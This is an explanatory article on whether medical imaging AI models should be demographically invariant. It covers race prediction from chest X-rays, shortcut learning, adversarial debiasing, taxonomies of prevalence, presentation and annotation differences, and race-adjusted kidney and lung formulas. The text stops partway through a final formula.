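# Demographic invariance as a fairness goal in medical imaging AI

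## How demographic information in medical images became a fairness question

Some researchers want diagnostic models, the programs that estimate from a medical image whether a patient has a disease, to be demographically invariant. This means that the way a model works does not reveal, or does not depend on, the patient's age, sex or recorded race. The idea comes from algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Here, a group means patients who share a recorded demographic attribute, such as women, people over 80 or patients recorded as Black.

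Diagnostic models are already common in hospitals. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices, 671 of them for radiology (Trafton, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*). Interest in making such models invariant to demographics grew after 2021, when a team of radiologists and computer scientists showed that neural networks can tell a patient's recorded race from an X-ray. Researchers still disagree about whether invariance is a good goal. Much of the disagreement is about the differences between what a model computes internally, the score it gives a patient, and the decision based on that score.

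### From image to diagnosis

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Most current diagnostic models are deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, a computer adjusts during training. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual layout. A series of layers, the backbone, turns the image into a list of numbers, the representation. A last layer, the prediction layer, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a risk score between 0 and 1. The paper's own networks produce 14 scores for every chest X-ray, one for each label, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and all 14 come from the same representation.

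A backbone *g* turns the image *x* into a representation *z* = *g*(*x*), and a prediction layer *h* turns that into a risk score *r* = *h*(*z*). Someone chooses a threshold τ, and the model calls the patient positive when *r* ≥ τ. These models receive only the image, not the patient's group, so if they treat two groups differently, the difference has come in through the pixels.

In ordinary training, known in technical papers as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), developers feed the network images with known diagnoses and adjust its weights to minimise the average error. This encourages the network to use anything in the image that helps predict the label, whether or not it relates to the disease. It is also hard to check afterwards what the network has picked up because, as Glocker and colleagues point out, the numbers in its internal representation of an image have no readable meaning,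 so nobody can simply look up the one for "female".

### Measuring a model on two groups

Suppose a hospital tests two groups of 1,000 patients for a disease. In group 1, 200 patients have the disease, and in group 2, 50 do. Prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease, is 20% in group 1 and 5% in group 2.

At the test's threshold, sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who test positive, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients who test positive. Suppose the sensitivity is 90% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups.

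| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Diseased (prevalence) | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Diseased, called positive | 180 | 45 |
| Diseased, called negative (missed) | 20 | 5 |
| Healthy, called positive (false alarm) | 80 | 95 |
| Healthy, called negative | 720 | 855 |
| All positive calls | 260 (26%) | 140 (14%) |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 45 / 140 = 32% |

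The positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, differs between the groups by more than a factor of two, although the test detects the disease equally well in both and makes 100 mistakes in each. The difference comes from prevalence. Group 2 has fewer diseased people and more healthy people, so it has fewer correct positive calls and more false alarms. Two out of three positive calls in group 2 are wrong.

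All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report a measure that needs no threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking. If a model added 0.1 to the score of everyone in one group, that group's AUROC would stay the same, but more of its healthy members would cross a shared threshold. A similar pattern occurs in practice. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models. On data from one Boston hospital, none had a significant race difference in AUROC, but 107 had a significant race difference in false positive rate.

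The remaining concept is calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the disease, so that 30% of patients who score 0.3 have it. Suppose the test in the table gives every patient it calls positive a score of 0.56. That score is right for the whole cohort, where 225 of the 400 positive calls are correct. But it is much too low for group 1, where 69% of positive calls are correct, and much too high for group 2, where 32% are.

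Researchers have turned these quantities into formal definitions of fairness, and three of them matter for invariance. Demographic parity requires that the model call the same share of every group positive. The example test fails this because it calls 26% of group 1 positive and 14% of group 2. A flawless test would also fail, because it would call exactly the diseased patients positive, 20% of group 1 and 5% of group 2. Equalized odds requires the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group, which the example test meets by construction. Calibration by group requires that a score correspond to the same probability of disease in every group, so that, for example, 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 have the disease in each. The example test fails this too, because a positive result would need a score of 0.69 in group 1 and 0.32 in group 2.

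### Networks that recognise recorded race

Age and sex leave visible marks on the body, and few radiologists would be surprised that a computer can estimate them from an X-ray. But radiologists widely, if tacitly, believed that medical images do not show a patient's race and that race is irrelevant to reading them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this belief in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained standard neural networks on images labeled with each patient's self-reported race, then measured how well the networks predicted that label for new patients. They treated race as a social, political and legal construct, not as a proxy for genetic ancestry.

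Most of the images came from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a third from Emory University in Atlanta. Together they hold about 680,000 images of some 209,000 patients. Black patients make up 5% of CheXpert and 47% of the Emory set. Six smaller collections added chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. The team tested each chest X-ray network first on unseen patients from its own collection and then on the other two collections. A network that had merely learned features specific to one hospital should do poorly on the second test.

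The networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on their home collections and 0.91 to 0.98 at the other hospitals. For chest CT, the AUROC was 0.96 on the home collection and 0.87 to 0.90 on outside data. For mammograms, it was 0.81.

The networks might have been detecting a confounder, some other factor that differs between groups and leaves a trace in the image. Gichoya and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they tried to predict race from the suspected factors alone. Body mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55, breast density 0.54, breast density together with age 0.61, and the diagnoses attached to each chest X-ray at most 0.61. Models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. Second, they removed factors from the images or held them constant. Black patients tend to have denser bones, so the team clipped the brightest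 pixels, where bone shows up; the AUROC for Black patients stayed at 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. The networks also did as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease as on all patients. However, training on a set with an equal distribution of disease lowered the AUROC on MIMIC-CXR to 0.75. Disease may therefore account for part of the signal, though the result for disease-free patients suggests that it cannot account for most of it.

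The team then degraded the images to find out where the information about race was. Blacking out any one ninth of an image made no difference, and in most cases a single ninth was enough to predict race. With the coarse structure filtered out, the networks still predicted race well, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the images as X-rays. Only heavy blurring (0.64 to 0.72) and added noise (0.74 to 0.80) reduced performance much, and even images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance.

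The claim that doctors cannot identify a patient's race from medical images rests on general professional belief, since Gichoya and colleagues did not test radiologists on the task. Glocker and colleagues add that radiologists are at least not trained for it. Gichoya's team also left out Hispanic patients, whose ethnicity the datasets recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse, such as Native Americans. They acknowledged a conflicting result from an earlier team, which reached an AUROC of only 0.66 for attributes such as race on 1,296 chest X-rays from one institution. The difference may be due to how that team pre-trained its network.

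Later work has made it a little clearer what the networks detect. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that a simple count of grey levels, with all anatomy discarded, is enough to identify race, and that the position in which staff take the X-ray contributes a large share of the signal. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race, and what success they had with race seemed to come from known confounders. *RadDiff* (2026), which introduces a method for describing in words how two sets of radiology images differ, also attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological factors. These findings weaken any suggestion that networks have discovered racial anatomy,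 but they do little to ease the concern about fairness, because signals from the scanner can mislead a diagnostic model just as anatomical signals can.

### The fear and the remedy

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that the ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance". They worried about how a diagnostic model might use that ability without anyone noticing. In *Reading Race*, the 2021 preprint of their study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues warned that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would have no way to tell. Two findings supported this concern. Earlier studies had reported that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in Black and female patients, and the team could predict race, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients, from the representation of a network trained only to detect disease.

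Stanford researcher James Zou, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?* (2023), gives an example of how a model could come to misuse a patient's racial group. Suppose patients of one race are mostly scanned on type A machines, because those are the machines where they live, while the training images of lung disease come mostly from type B machines. A network can then reduce its average error by treating the marks of a type A machine as a sign of health, and it will miss lung disease in people scanned on those machines. Machine learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, and it may stop predicting the label elsewhere.

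A model can use group membership as a shortcut. In the example cohort, a network that can detect group 1 lowers its average error by raising the score of everyone in it, since disease is four times as common there. Whether that is a fault depends on where the difference comes from. If group 1 really has more disease, the higher scores are partly justified. But if the hospital happened to recruit its group 1 patients from a specialist clinic, the model will produce false alarms for group 1 at other hospitals. Glocker and colleagues describe this second kind of case when they warn of "undesirable correlations in the (historical) training data".

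In 2024, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), several of whom had worked with Gichoya, found further evidence. Trafton reports that the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This correlation across models fits the shortcut explanation but does not prove it.

A seemingly direct remedy is to remove all trace of the patient's group from the representation, because the prediction layer has no other input. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) describes how warnings about race detection contributed to an active line of research on this approach, much of it based on adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the patient's group from the representation. Whenever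 it succeeds, the training procedure adjusts the backbone to make the group harder to predict, while preserving whatever helps with the diagnosis. Ideally, the resulting representation is useful for diagnosis but useless for predicting the group.

Gichoya co-authored an early attempt, *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning* (Correa, Jeong and colleagues, 2021), which applied adversarial debiasing to chest X-rays and mammograms and reported smaller racial disparities with diagnostic performance preserved. *Stride-Net* (2026) combines an adversary with other training terms to obtain chest X-ray representations that are "uninformative of sensitive attributes". *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) tested a related approach on 34,809 images from eight groups defined by combinations of age, sex and ethnicity.

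Gichoya and colleagues, who had helped raise the concern, doubted from the start that "colorblind" models were possible in medical imaging, because the racial signal had proved so hard to isolate. They noted that critics had already called the approach ineffective or harmful in some settings, and recommended that developers audit models for racial bias and design them to equalise outcomes. Gichoya also told Emory University (2022) that models' ability to read race might one day help to reduce bias, once researchers understood it. *FairREAD* (2024) warns that removing demographic information can also remove clinically relevant information. Its method removes demographic information from the image representation, then adds the patient's recorded attributes back in.

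### The challenge to invariance

The most systematic objection came from Eike Petersen, Enzo Ferrante, Melanie Ganz and Aasa Feragen in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023). They accepted that shortcuts are a real danger, but asked whether a model that does not encode the group would be fairer. A representation encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from it better than by chance. They concluded that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, in a paper that was almost entirely theoretical. In September 2026, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues replaced it with *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, which restates the mathematics and tests it on five tabular datasets, covering subjects such as income and credit, and on two chest X-ray tasks. They concluded that invariance is "neither *desirable*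 nor *sufficient*".

Both papers depend on distinguishing three requirements that are often all called "invariance." Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group, so that nobody could guess a patient's group from it better than by chance. Class-conditional invariance requires the same distribution in every group only among patients with the same diagnosis, so representations of diseased women must have the same distribution as those of diseased men, and likewise for healthy women and men. Counterfactual invariance requires that the prediction for a single patient not change if only that patient's demographic attribute were different.

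Most of the engineering work pursues marginal invariance. Petersen and colleagues argued that this is an odd match for the fear that started the debate, that two patients with similar bodies and the same disease might get different predictions because of their group. That fear is about how a model treats individuals, so it is closer to counterfactual invariance, the hardest of the three to define for a medical image.

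## Which differences between patient groups carry diagnostic information

Whether to remove demographic information from a model depends on why that information helps the model find disease. Age helps with Alzheimer's disease because older people get it more often, which will still be true at other hospitals, so removing age would discard a risk factor that doctors use. Recorded race might help with skin cancer only because some patients in the training data had trouble seeing a dermatologist. That pattern could be absent elsewhere, and a model that relied on it would base its diagnoses partly on unequal access to care.

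### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024) sets out a scheme for sorting differences between patient groups by what a perfect model would learn from a dataset. If a model that made no errors on its training data would still treat two groups differently, the cause is in the data, and a more accurate model will not remove it.

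The scheme splits what an image shows into two parts. One part, X_Z, consists of the signs that the disease causes. The other, X_A, consists of features that come with membership of a group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z could be the lesion itself and X_A the colour of the skin around it, an example from Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call a dataset unbiased if someone who already knows X_Z learns nothing more about the label Y from X_A:

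P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

In such a dataset, ordinary training gives a model no reason to use the group's features. Three kinds of difference between groups can break the equation:

- **Prevalence.** The disease Z is more common in one group, so P(Z | a) varies with the group a.
- **Presentation.** The same disease looks different in different groups, so P(X_Z | Z, a) varies.
- **Annotation.** Doctors or software give the same condition different labels in different groups, so P(Y | Z, a) varies.

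Any of the three differences can exist in the population or arise because a dataset contains only the patients who reached the clinic. For each difference, Jones and colleagues give one example where the model should learn from it and one where it should not.

| Difference | A model should learn from it | A model should not copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatologists changes how often patients of each race in the dataset have skin cancer |
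| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of the disease |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis from a CT scan | Software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English |

### Why the data cannot show which differences are legitimate

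The two examples in each row of the table can produce identical data. In the example cohort, 20% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 had the disease. Those rates may hold for the two groups everywhere. Or perhaps 10% of people in both groups have the disease, but members of group 1 live far from the hospital and come in only when they feel very ill, while members of group 2 live nearby and come in even for mild symptoms. Either explanation could produce the same 2,000 images with the same labels, so a researcher cannot determine from that data alone which one is true.

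Suppose 10% of both groups at another hospital have the disease, and the test still has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. A positive result there means a 50% chance of disease in either group. A model calibrated on the old data would put that chance at 69% for group 1 and 32% for group 2, needlessly alarming the first group and falsely reassuring the second. If prevalence instead differs between the groups as it did in the old data, those numbers are right, and a model that gave both groups the same score would be wrong.

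Jones and colleagues point out that researchers can always construct opposing causal explanations that fit a given dataset equally well, so every method for reducing or measuring bias relies on an assumption about causes. They recommend that developers state this assumption openly. The developer first identifies which of the three differences is present, then makes the ethical decision of whether to preserve it. In making that decision, the developer considers whether the difference would still exist where the hospital will use the model, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would accept the use of the patient's group. The developer chooses a training method and a fairness measure only after making this decision.

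This procedure bases the decision on medical knowledge instead of statistics, but medical knowledge can also be wrong, as it was about race in kidney medicine. Most real datasets are more complicated than the procedure assumes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that one dataset may contain several differences, some legitimate and some not, and in 2023 they knew of no image analysis method that could handle both kinds together. They also warn people who audit models that a disease that looks different in two groups may be harder to see in one of them, so a gap in accuracy does not by itself show that the model is unfair.

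### Five diseases

Breast cancer has one of the most extreme differences in prevalence between women and men. The American Cancer Society expected about 317,000 new cases of invasive breast cancer in women and 2,800 in men in the United States in 2025, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Petersen and colleagues use this case to explain why a model should not call the same share of men and women positive. A model that could not tell male breasts from female ones would also have to judge male tissue by female standards, because nearly all its training images would come from women.

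The 100-to-1 ratio does not apply directly to patients in the clinic, however. Men do not attend routine screening and usually have a mammogram only after someone notices a lump, so cancer is far more common among men who have mammograms than among men in general. The relevant prevalence for a model is the prevalence among patients who will have the scan.

Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes more common with age. In *Racial Variations in the Prevalence of Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma*, Tielsch, Sommer and colleagues (1991) found that prevalence among Black participants in Baltimore rose from 1.23% at ages 40 to 49 to 11.26% at 80 and over. Among White participants it rose from 0.92% to 2.16%. Suppose a sign in the eye is ten times as common in people with glaucoma as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a Black patient with the sign has an 11% chance of glaucoma in their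 forties and a 56% chance at 80 or over. A model that could not use age would have to give both patients the same score.

But ageing also changes the part of the eye that doctors examine for glaucoma. Both glaucoma and normal ageing thin the layer of nerve fibres around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Normative profile of retinal nerve fiber layer thickness* reports that in healthy Omani adults this layer averages about 95 micrometres, is thicker in women, and loses about 2 micrometres per decade. At that rate, a healthy person loses about 8 micrometres between the ages of 40 and 80. So although older patients are more likely to have glaucoma, a slightly thin nerve layer is weaker evidence of it in them than in younger patients.

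The way researchers collect data can exaggerate a real link between age and disease. Sharma (2026) points out in *Shortcut or Overlap?* that the healthy people in PAPILA, a public glaucoma dataset, are younger than the patients, so inferring age can help a model more there than it would in a clinic. In a larger set of eye photographs, age and sex alone predicted glaucoma with an AUROC of 0.63 and cataract with 0.73. Ageing and glaucoma do alter the same tissue, but Sharma attributed the models' reliance on age to a shortcut, based on a test with age-matched patients.

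The definition of an enlarged heart can depend on the patient group, depending on the test. On a chest X-ray, doctors often divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest. The usual cutoff, which appears in *Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection*, is 0.50 for all adults. Ultrasound standards, however, differ by sex. For the common linear method, the 2015 guidelines of the American and European heart imaging societies put the upper limit for the mass of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, at 95 grams per square metre of body surface in women and 115 in men, so a value of 105 is abnormal for a woman but normal for a man.

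Most doctors consider this annotation difference legitimate. *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information* (2025) trained networks to detect severe thickening of the left ventricle from chest X-rays, without giving them the patient's age or sex, and then measured how much information about age and sex the networks had retained. The paper acknowledges that such traces raise questions about fairness but considers them clinically relevant, since the diagnosis often depends on age-specific and sex-specific criteria. A network without information about sex might measure the heart perfectly and still be unable to select the right limit. If the training labels instead came from the single X-ray cutoff of 0.50, the rule that the network has to learn would not depend on sex.

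**Alzheimer's disease** is like glaucoma in that age affects both the risk of disease and the appearance of the organ. *Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (Alzheimer's Association, 2025) estimates that about 5% of Americans aged 65 to 74 have Alzheimer's dementia, 13% of those aged 75 to 84, and 33% of those 85 and over. The disease shrinks the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, but so does normal ageing. *A meta-analysis of hippocampal atrophy rates in Alzheimer's disease* (Barnes, Bartlett et al., 2009) found an average loss of 4.66% a year in patients and 1.41% in healthy people. If those rates stayed constant, six years of Alzheimer's disease would shrink the hippocampus by about a quarter, as much as 20 years of normal ageing. A model given a single scan without the patient's age could not tell which of the two had made the hippocampus small.

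A model can also look better at detecting disease than it is because it has learned to recognise old people. Several teams have tried to detect Alzheimer's disease from retinal scans, since the eye shows some signs of it. *Early Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Retinal OCT Images* (2025) describes an earlier model whose AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.76 when its developers trained it on patients and healthy people of the same age. The 2025 study's own best network, which looked for signs up to four years before diagnosis in a sample matched by age and sex, reached 0.62. Age does predict the disease, so using it was not a mistake, but the extra accuracy was worth little to a doctor who already knows the patient's age.

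In **skin cancer**, some differences between patient groups are legitimate diagnostic information and others are not. The American Cancer Society estimates that the lifetime risk of melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, is about 1 in 33 for White Americans and 1 in 1,000 for Black Americans. The groups also tend to get different types of melanoma. *Acral Lentiginous Melanoma* (Bradford, Goldstein and colleagues, 2009) covers a type that grows on the palms, on the soles and under the nails. It accounted for 36% of melanomas in Black patients but only a small percentage in White patients. Across all groups, 80% of patients with this type survived it for at least five years, compared with 91% for melanoma as a whole.

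A model that learned only that dark skin means low risk would be right on average but would dangerously underestimate the risk of a dark spot on the sole of the foot. A model that ignored skin tone would miss the difference in overall risk and might misread lesions that look different on darker skin. A good model needs to consider skin tone together with the lesion's location on the body. It also needs training data in which cancer rates reflect how common the disease is, not who was able to see a dermatologist.

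Age and sex may need to be handled differently even within a single task. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, drew training sets with controlled mixes of patients from 35,884 skin lesion images. The accuracy gap between men and women mostly depended on the mix of the training data, but younger patients always got the most accurate results, whatever the mix. This suggests that lesions in older patients are harder to classify, so adding more images of older patients is unlikely to close the gap on its own.

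### Do breasts explain worse chest X-ray results in women?

A plausible biological explanation can still fail when tested. Breast tissue casts a shadow on chest X-rays and can hide disease in the lower lungs, which Ferrante and Echeveste note hampers human radiologists as well. Earlier research had found that some models did worse on women even when every patient in the training set was a woman. Several researchers therefore suspected that anatomy caused the gap. If they were right, the gap would be a presentation difference, and more images of women would not remove it.

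Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They used two American collections, with 112,120 images of 30,850 patients from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 190,299 images of 64,224 patients from CheXpert. Some patients had more than 80 images, so the team kept only one per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible. They trained separate networks for each disease on sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women, and repeated this for ten random splits of the data. They always tested on equal numbers of men and women.

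They obtained three results that count against the anatomical explanation:

- For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, networks trained and tested on the NIH images did better on men whatever the share of women in training. On CheXpert they did better on women. If anatomy were the main cause, the gap should point the same way in both collections.
- The team cut off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.
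- When the team trained pneumothorax networks on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, regardless of where the training images came from.

Weng and colleagues concluded that the gaps came mainly from features of the datasets, not fundamental physiological differences, though they described their rejection of the anatomical explanation as tentative. They did not determine which features were responsible, but listed label errors, image quality and differences in patients' other conditions as candidates. The cropping experiment was also fairly blunt, because it removed the lower part of the lungs along with the breasts. It shows that breast shadows do not explain most of these gaps in AUROC, but the shadows could still sometimes hide disease or affect the error rates at a particular threshold.

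Some evidence supported label errors as an explanation. Networks did considerably better when the team chose an image that showed the disease instead of a random image of the same patient, and the difference was larger in the NIH collection. The likely reason is that the labelling software had marked many images of ill patients as normal. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later drew attention to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In both collections, networks were more likely to give a negative result to patients without a drain. They did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, who most need a diagnosis. If the proportion of patients who already have a drain differs between men and women in a test set, the network's accuracy will also differ between them, for a reason unrelated to anatomy.

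Raumanns and colleagues, however, cite an earlier experiment in which a network that looked for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans did markedly better on women than on men, although the training data had equal numbers of both. They take this as a sign that physiology can cause such gaps. But Weng's results show why equal numbers in one dataset are not enough to establish that cause. Anatomy would become the better explanation only if the gap reappeared in the same direction in other datasets.

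### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Doctors have also had to abandon group differences that they had treated as legitimate for years. The best-known example is in estimating the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. CKD-EPI, a widely used formula from 2009, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the data used to develop it had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same measured GFR.

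The race factor made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, a patient can start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list when the estimate falls to 20 or below. The adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 20.9, so that patient had to wait, while a White patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level qualified. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for muscle mass or any other cause of higher creatinine, and that the formula gave no sensible result for patients with one Black parent. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that kept age and sex but left out race.

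Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the formulas with direct measurements:

| Formula | Typical error, Black participants | Typical error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, developed without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

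Errors are medians, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. Leaving out race shifted the error between groups rather than making the formula more accurate for everyone. The new formula is more likely to detect kidney disease in Black patients and less likely to detect it in others. Formulas that left out race but added a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups.

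In 2023, the US transplant network told hospitals to find Black patients whose waiting time the old formula had reduced and to credit them with the lost time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had received an average of two years' credit, the Associated Press reported.

A breathing test compares the volume of air a patient can blow out with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the expected volume was lower for Black patients, so doctors were more likely to consider their low readings normal. Black patients' lower average volumes may partly reflect poverty, pollution and poor health care, in which case the formula treated the effects of disadvantage as normal. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral reference values in 2023.

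*Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) projects that replacing race-based equations with race-neutral ones in the United States would change the diagnosis of impaired breathing for 12.5 million people. The number of Black people diagnosed with one broad type of impairment would rise by 141%, and the number of White people diagnosed with it would fall by 69%. Disability payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion a year, but a diagnosis can also hurt a patient, for example by ruling out a job or an operation. The race-neutral equations predicted symptoms, hospital use and death about as well as the race-based ones.

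Both formulas created what Jones and colleagues call annotation differences, because the same blood test or breathing test result received a different label depending on the patient's race. Detecting race in an image would have helped a model trained on those labels to predict them, and its developers could have defended this by citing official guidelines.

A study of eye measurements in Omani adults recommends the opposite, reference values specific to each population, on the grounds that values drawn mostly from White people could lead to wrong diagnoses. Its case for adjusting by age and sex is strong, and the kidney formula also adjusts for both. Its case for adjusting by population resembles the one that lung specialists have abandoned. A difference in averages between populations does not show what causes the difference or whether the lower average is healthy.

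### What recorded age and sex add to an image

If a model already extracts the information it needs about a patient's age and sex from the image, adding the recorded values as inputs should make no difference. Several recent studies compared models with and without these inputs, although few set out to study fairness.

*Enhancing Radiographic Disease Detection with MetaCheX, a Context-Aware Multimodal Model* (He and Chen, 2025) added age, sex and body mass index to networks for detecting five findings on chest X-rays. *Demographic-aware fine-grained visual recognition of pediatric wrist pathologies* (2025) did something similar for children's wrists, where age and sex matter because bones are still growing and girls' bones mature earlier. Three other studies covered narrowing of the spinal canal in the neck (*Deep learning-based prediction of cervical canal stenosis from mid-sagittal T2-weighted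 MRI*), type 2 diabetes (*Interpretable hybrid deep learning features of pectoralis on low-dose chest CT*) and the stage of Parkinson's disease (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Multiclass Classification of Three-Dimensional Brain Images*).

| Task | Measure | Image only | With recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five findings, chest X-ray | Average AUROC | 0.855 | 0.882 |
| Wrist injuries and diseases in children, X-ray | Accuracy | 76.0% (best of eight networks) | 82.2% (a different network) |
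| Narrowed spinal canal, MRI | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Type 2 diabetes, chest CT | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| Parkinson's stage, brain images, network A | Accuracy | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| Parkinson's stage, brain images, network B | Accuracy | 0.696 | 0.686 |

There are reasons to be cautious about the two clearest gains. He and Chen, who worked at two American high schools, report single figures without confidence intervals. Adding the recorded attributes to one of their three networks lowered its AUROC for fluid around the lungs from 0.930 to 0.914. They also claim that the extra data reduces bias, but give no results by group. In the wrist study, the two figures in the table come from different networks, which may account for part of the difference. Accuracy with age alone was 79.7%.

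In the spinal study, patients with and without the narrowing differed significantly in age and sex, yet adding these recorded values did not improve the network's performance. Either the network had already picked up the relevant information from the scan, or the narrowing was visible enough that age and sex were not needed. The diabetes result fits the second explanation better. Age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking together predicted diabetes with an AUROC of only 0.513 in that study's external test group, hardly better than chance, so they could add little to the network's predictions.

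Some published gains are even weaker evidence about the value of demographic data. *Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan* reports that one network's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 92.8% when demographic data, outlines of brain regions and the averaging of several models were added together. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the patient's age.

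### A model's own encoding or a recorded category?

Petersen and colleagues argue that it can be an advantage for a model to encode demographic information that it learns from the image. A model that is given a patient's recorded group, or that applies a different threshold to each group, relies on crude social categories. A model that works from the image could learn only the aspects of sex or ethnicity that matter for the diagnosis, and could place patients on a continuous scale. This might help patients who do not fit the usual categories, such as people of mixed race or nonbinary people. Petersen and colleagues call this view highly idealised and say it is an open question whether models learn this way.

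The kidney example supports using more direct measurements in place of demographic categories, since cystatin C did better than a racial category. In a similar example from imaging, the network in *Deep Learning Prediction of Personalized Peripapillary Retinal Nerve Fiber Layer Thickness Norms* predicts from an image of the patient's own eye how thick the nerve fibre layer should be if the eye is healthy, instead of taking the normal thickness from a table. The gap between the predicted and actual thickness matched patients' loss of vision substantially better than the usual measurements did. Such a network can take account of any signs of age or sex in the eye without assigning the patient to a group.

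Petersen and colleagues also cite Glocker's team, who found that the representation of a network trained only to find disease revealed far less about patients' demographics than that of a network trained to predict them. This suggests that ordinary training does not make a network encode demographic information for its own sake. But Parikh and colleagues found that all their ordinary models encoded more of this information than accurate prediction required. In their chest X-ray model for edema (fluid in the lungs), a probe could recover the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.98. They reduced this to 0.60, while the AUROC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83.

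In the example cohort, someone who knew only each patient's true diagnosis could guess the patient's group with an AUROC of 0.575. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly would reveal at least that much about group membership. Differences in how disease presents can justify a higher AUROC, and so can predicting many diseases at once, because each diagnosis adds information about the group. Still, an AUROC of 0.98 is far above what the difference in prevalence alone would explain.

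The argument also assumes that the image contains the information, which is often untrue. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained networks to predict group membership in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. From chest X-rays they could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.98 or more, and age and race with at least 0.92. From photographs of the retina, age reached 0.81 and sex only 0.64. They explain why this matters with a formula for the probability of a disease *y* given an image *x*:

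p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

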